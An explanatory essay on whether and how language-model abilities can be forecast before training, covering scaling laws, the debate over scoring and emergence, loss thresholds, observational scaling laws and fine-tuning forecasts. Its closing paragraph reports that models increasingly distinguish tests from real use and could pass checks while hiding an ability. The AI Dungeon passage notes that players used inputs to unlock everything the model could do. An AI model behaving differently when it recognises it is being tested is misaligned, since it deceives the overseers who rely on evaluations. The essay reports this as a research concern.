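By 2022, developers could forecast a language model's average error before they trained it, but not what the model would be able to do. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, called this paradoxical and warned that harmful abilities could appear as unexpectedly as useful ones. Researchers have since argued about whether new abilities really appear suddenly, and several groups have tried to predict them.

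### A smooth average and abrupt abilities

The average error falls along a scaling law, a curve that researchers fit to models of different sizes. A common form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss on new text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can predict every word of a text. Researchers estimate E, A, B and the two exponents from a series of small models, then use the formula to forecast the loss of a larger one.

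Loss falls steadily but slowly as models grow. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that the loss of the smaller Pythia models was proportional to N^−0.083, where N is the number of parameters, so ten times as many parameters reduced the loss by about 17%.

Ganguli and colleagues contrasted this smooth curve with three abrupt changes. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The model with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects on which guessing gives 25%, models in DeepMind's Gopher family with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%. The model with 280 billion scored 60%. In a Google family, the share of generated programs that solved the problem set barely changed over a hundredfold increase in model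 size, then rose from 6% to 13% when the size next doubled.

A model's average prediction error can fall smoothly even when its ability at one task jumps, because any one task makes up a tiny part of the text that the model learns to predict. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with the weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a particular day.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues gathered many more cases. Their full list has 137 entries, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). The table shows a few of them.

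| Ability | Model family | Parameters when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering trick questions truthfully | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |
| Solving maths problems better by writing out the reasoning | LaMDA | 68 billion |
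| Adding eight-digit numbers, after fine-tuning to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million |

Experts misjudged the task in the fourth row, called Word in Context. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one example, and its developers suspected that models that read text only from left to right were unsuited to it. But PaLM, which also reads from left to right, succeeded once Google scaled it from 62 to 540 billion parameters.

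The last row shows that these sizes are not fixed. A model with 40 million parameters could add eight-digit numbers after training on the intermediate steps, while GPT-3 needed thousands of times as many parameters to do shorter sums without that training. Wei and colleagues also expected better training data to lower the thresholds.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers use "emergent" for any ability that developers did not explicitly train. Such an ability may improve gradually as models grow, so it might not be emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense.

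### All-or-nothing scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, it solves the whole task with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of solving the task |
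|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Suppose a task has ten independent steps and a model gets credit only if every step is correct. Raising its accuracy on each step from 0.5 to 0.7 adds two correct steps on average, as does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9, but the first improvement raises the score by only 3 percentage points and the second by 32. If researchers gave credit for each step, they would see steady progress.

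Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model that solves 0.1% of tasks has about a 90% chance of failing every task in a 100-task test. Researchers would then record a score of zero and might conclude that the model lacked the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models that had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they scored answers by the number of wrong digits instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more problems, even the small models did better than chance. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer, roughly as the formula predicts, although errors in different digits are not truly independent.

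They then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks that was the source of many of the claimed cases. More than 92% of the emergent abilities there appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the correct text, and the other gives a mark only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. By choosing a strict enough score, they could also produce apparent emergence in image networks, where nobody had reported it. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that larger models do perform better but that there was no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts.

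The same arithmetic applies to Ganguli and colleagues' addition example. If each answer consisted of three independent digits, scores of 8% and 80% would correspond to getting 43% and 93% of the digits right. A score just under 1% would correspond to about 21%, already twice the rate of guessing. Scoring only whole answers therefore explains why the ability seemed to start from nothing, but accuracy per digit would still have risen fast.

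### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that the paper did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. One practical objection is that the score people care about is often all-or-nothing, as Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, so knowing that the share of correct lines is rising smoothly is little help in predicting when models will write working programs. That prediction also requires knowing how the errors combine.

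Some jumps also remain under smoother scores. Snell and colleagues found that the probability that models gave to the correct answer still rose abruptly on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists further sharp changes, including in the loss on single examples and in models' internal activity during training. It concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all of the reported cases.

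A smooth score can also hide a lack of progress. Schaeffer and colleagues made several jumps disappear by switching to the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. On a question with four options, a model that gives a random option a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option a probability of 25% scores 0.75. Neither model's probabilities contain any information about the answer, so a model could halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident.

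Some disagreements arise because too few models were tested. With five models spread over a ten-thousandfold range of computing power, a steep but smooth curve looks like a step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking whether a claimed jump remains when the score is changed, when easy and hard questions are examined separately, and when the prompt is changed. The prompt matters because a larger model may have gained only the ability to learn from the examples the prompt contains.

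### Thresholds in training error

A model's size is a poor guide to how much it has learned. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore compared models by training loss rather than size in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*.

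Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens of English and Chinese. Every 43 billion tokens or so, they saved a copy of each model and tested it on 12 sets of tasks. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, all three models performed at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The threshold remained when they measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy.

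The multiple-choice format cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the steadily improving sets also consisted of multiple-choice exam questions. Du and colleagues suspect that the four late sets are simply harder. The agreement among these four is less striking than it sounds, because two are collections of exam questions, one in English and one in Chinese, and the other two are the same maths problems in both languages. The value of 2.2 applies only to these models, because loss depends on the training text and how developers divide it into tokens.

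Measuring by loss makes forecasting easier once researchers know the threshold for an ability, because they can then use the scaling law to estimate how large a model must be to reach it. But they cannot find the threshold by testing only models that have not reached it, because those models all score the same. Du and colleagues therefore concluded that extrapolating the scores of weaker models cannot reveal every ability of stronger ones.

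A model's internal progress may be more gradual than its scores. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that slowly built useful internal features while their performance stayed poor, and then suddenly mastered the whole task. Researchers could use these features as an early warning, but they would have to know what to look for.

### Many skills learned one by one

Michaud and colleagues proposed a way for sudden abilities to produce a smooth average. Suppose that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills or facts, each of which a model has either learned or not. Suppose also that models learn the most frequently useful ones first, and that the kth most useful skill helps with a share of the text proportional to

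k^−(α+1)

If every skill reduces the loss by the same amount where it applies, the loss that a model could still remove after learning n skills is proportional to the sum of these shares from n + 1 onwards. That sum is roughly proportional to

n^−α

which is a smooth power law like the ones in the scaling formula. The steps are invisible because each is so small. With the exponent of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured, the thousandth skill removes less than a hundredth of 1% of the remaining loss, even if it is something that users would notice at once, such as adding three-digit numbers.

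The theory also relates the number of skills a model learns to its size and training data. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, twice as many skills need twice as many parameters. If a model must see a skill a certain number of times to learn it, the amount of data required depends on the rarest skill. Learning twice as many skills then takes 2^(α+1) times as much data, or about 2.1 times with this exponent.

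Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial dataset of 500 tasks, some much more common than others. In each task, the network saw 100 binary digits and had to say whether the number of ones among three particular digits was odd or even. It had to find the right combination of three, because no single digit or pair of digits predicts the answer, so adding up weak signals doesn't help. As the team increased the data or the size of the network, the network learned each task rather suddenly, roughly from the most common to the rarest, while the average error fell smoothly.

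Real language models fit the theory less neatly. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. Models would show this pattern if most predictions depended on several skills, but a model that learned everything gradually would produce similar curves. The theory shows that abilities can appear suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly, but it doesn't establish that language models consist of separate skills.

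Later work has found more evidence for hidden jumps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes research that divided language models' training examples into groups and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. It also reviews work showing that models learn the parts of a task before the whole.

If models learn skills in order of how often the training text calls for them, a developer could in principle predict the next skills by counting. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that Michaud and colleagues' model predicts the effect of adding parameters accurately but usually underestimates how fast longer training reduces the error. The paper instead proposes a "domino" model, in which some skills begin to develop only after others are complete. A forecaster would then need to know which skills depend on which, and could not learn this by counting how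 often the text calls for each skill.

### Extrapolating from small models

The most direct way to forecast an ability is to train several small models, fit a curve to their scores and extend it to larger models. This can work even for much larger models if the small ones already have some of the ability. Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI's forecast of some of GPT-4's abilities, which used models trained with as little as a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

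The method is much less reliable in general. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published attempts to predict task scores from the losses of smaller models. After a suitable transformation, the scores closely followed a straight-line trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely.

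Multiple-choice tests are harder to forecast than one would expect, given that they involve no chain of steps. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain why. They followed five families of models through each stage of computing a score on 12 such tests.

The model first gives the correct answer some probability among everything it might write. On a set of school science questions, this probability had a correlation of more than 0.75 with computing power for about 90% of the questions. The next stage, comparing the correct answer only with the listed wrong ones, reduced that share to 40%. Scoring the result as right or wrong reduced it further.

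Accuracy is hard to forecast because the probabilities of the wrong answers also change with scale. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, while a larger model gives them 6% and 9%. The larger model gives the correct answer three times the probability but gets the question wrong. It may have learned which answers sound plausible before learning which one is true.

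A forecaster would therefore also need to predict the probability of each wrong option. In the 2024 study, the Brier score, which is smoother than accuracy, tracked computing power better but did not recover the predictability lost once the wrong answers entered the calculation. This weakens the earlier suggestion by some of the same researchers that changing the score makes abilities predictable.

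### How small an experiment can be

If small experiments were reliable, researchers could run thousands of them with the compute needed for one large one. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, October 2026) reported that scaling laws for loss hold even for models with 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on one graphics processor. One run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs of that size.

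Earlier studies had missed the pattern because small models are very sensitive to the settings developers choose before training, such as the size of each weight adjustment. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The team therefore tried many settings at each size and kept the best. With 4 settings, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 it was still too noisy to estimate. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and it predicted larger models accurately only with 256.

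Even then, the extrapolation worked only over a limited range of model sizes. The team fitted curves to models of up to 34 million parameters and predicted the loss at 268 million, about eight times as large. When they repeated the fit with different samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes, mainly because the estimates of E, the loss that no model can remove, varied widely.

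Their comparison of two network designs, which differ in where they rescale the numbers that pass between layers, illustrates the consequences. The second design appeared to overtake the first at sizes beyond those tested when each had its own E, but the first stayed ahead when both had the same E. The first design did better within the range of the data, but which one wins at large scale depended on an assumption that could not be checked against the data.

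A forecast of loss is also not enough to forecast abilities. Lourie and colleagues rely on the finding, which Du and colleagues also reported, that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they were trained on the same data. This relationship doesn't hold when the data change. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of the open model OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training text. At the same loss on a common set of web pages, the second version had begun to do better than chance on MMLU and the first had not. Developers often change their data from one model to the next, so they cannot assume that an old threshold still applies.

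### Predicting one ability from others

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used 77 public models from 21 families instead of training new ones. They collected the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, then reduced them to a few underlying scores, much as Kosinski and colleagues had reduced Facebook users' Likes. One underlying score, a sort of general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three together explained about 97%.

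Within each family, these underlying scores rose steadily with the logarithm of computing power. Some families got more ability than others from the same computing power, but the relationship between the underlying scores and a more complex ability was similar across families. Ruan and colleagues described it as

success rate ≈ σ(b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃ + a)

where S₁ to S₃ are the underlying scores, training data determine the other constants, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The curve explains why an ability can seem to appear suddenly. As the sum in brackets rises from −4 to −2, the success rate goes from 2% to 12%. The next rise of the same size takes it to 50%.

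To test the method, they usually fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and used it to predict the results of 30 stronger ones. It worked well on four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, and its predictions were much better than those based on computing power alone. The method also used weaker models' results to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps.

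Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024. That September, they checked them on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the forecasts held. This was the most convincing test because the team had fixed the formulas before those models came out and so could not have adjusted them to fit.

The formula can only predict a new model's abilities from its scores on the standard tests, so someone has to build the model first or forecast those scores separately. The weaker models used to fit the formula also need to show some sign of the ability. Ruan and colleagues could often predict where the sharp rise would occur using models that scored only slightly better than chance, but if every model scores exactly at chance, there is nothing to fit.

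Forecasts also depend on the quality of the standard tests. A model may have seen the questions during training, some of the official answers are wrong, and changing the names in an arithmetic problem can change the score. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that observational scaling laws ignore such measurement error, so their main underlying score largely reflects a model's size and their formulas fit the particular tests too closely. Kearns built an alternative in which size influences abilities and abilities influence test scores, which are assumed to contain some error, and it predicted results on unfamiliar tests more accurately. This is a reason to doubt that Ruan and colleagues' formulas, though successful in their own forecasts, would do as well on a task unlike the standard tests.

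### Fine-tuning as a preview

Snell and colleagues took on the hardest version of the problem, in which every available model is still guessing. Their method uses the fact that fine-tuning on a task can bring out an ability in a model too weak to show it from a prompt. It has four steps:

1. Take copies of a small model from different stages of its training, none of which can do the task when given only a few examples in a prompt.
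2. Fine-tune each copy on the task several times, using a different number of examples, D, each time.
3. For each D, find the training loss at which scores begin to rise. With more examples, they begin to rise in weaker copies.
4. Fit a curve to these thresholds and extend it down to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

The curve that worked best was

threshold(D) = k(log D)^a + C

where k, a and C come from the data. In practice, the team fitted the thresholds and this curve together. They used copies of OpenLLaMA with 3 billion parameters to predict when the models with 7 and 13 billion would succeed, and came close to the true threshold on all four tests they tried. They then left out the more advanced copies to see how early a forecast was possible.

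| Test | Computing power needed for the ability, relative to the most advanced model used in the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K maths problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data. A fourfold lead in compute therefore covers a model with twice the parameters and twice the data, a modest step between generations. The forecasts were also not perfectly consistent, since one for the maths problems failed between two that succeeded.

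The team also made a forecast it could not check. The three open LLaMA 2 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. Fine-tuning them suggested that the ability to solve these problems would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Confirming this would take a larger model trained on the same data.

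Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning shifts the threshold. It may reveal an ability the model already has, as Burns and colleagues suspected in their work on weak teachers, or it may speed up a change that further training would have produced anyway. The difference could matter for abilities that combine many skills, such as working as an agent, because a few hundred examples may be too few to teach all those skills. The method also requires someone to name the ability in advance and collect examples of it.

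### Testing before release

A developer who cannot forecast an ability can still test for it in the finished model. Tests work best for abilities that people already have reason to expect. For example, security was already a recognised concern, so the AI Security Institute could measure Claude Mythos Preview's security skills, which the model had not been trained for.

Nobody can test a model for every use, and Ganguli and colleagues warned that even after training, a model's creators may be unaware of most of what it can do, because some abilities stay hidden until a user happens to ask for them. They tried language models as recommendation systems, which developers rarely used them for, and found that larger models did this increasingly well with very little adaptation. They also described AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on a fine-tuned version of GPT-3. Players discovered that with the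 right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject, which gave them access to nearly everything the underlying model could do.

A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, and at that rate a million attempts by users would produce 30,000 successes. The model may also do better with help the testers did not give it. Writing out intermediate steps let a tiny model do eight-digit addition, and users may find similar methods after release. Fine-tuning a model on a suspected ability before release is a stricter check than prompting, because it can reveal an ability that ordinary prompts do not.

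Official assessments have become more cautious about such testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It adds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could pass every check and still have the ability the testers were looking for.
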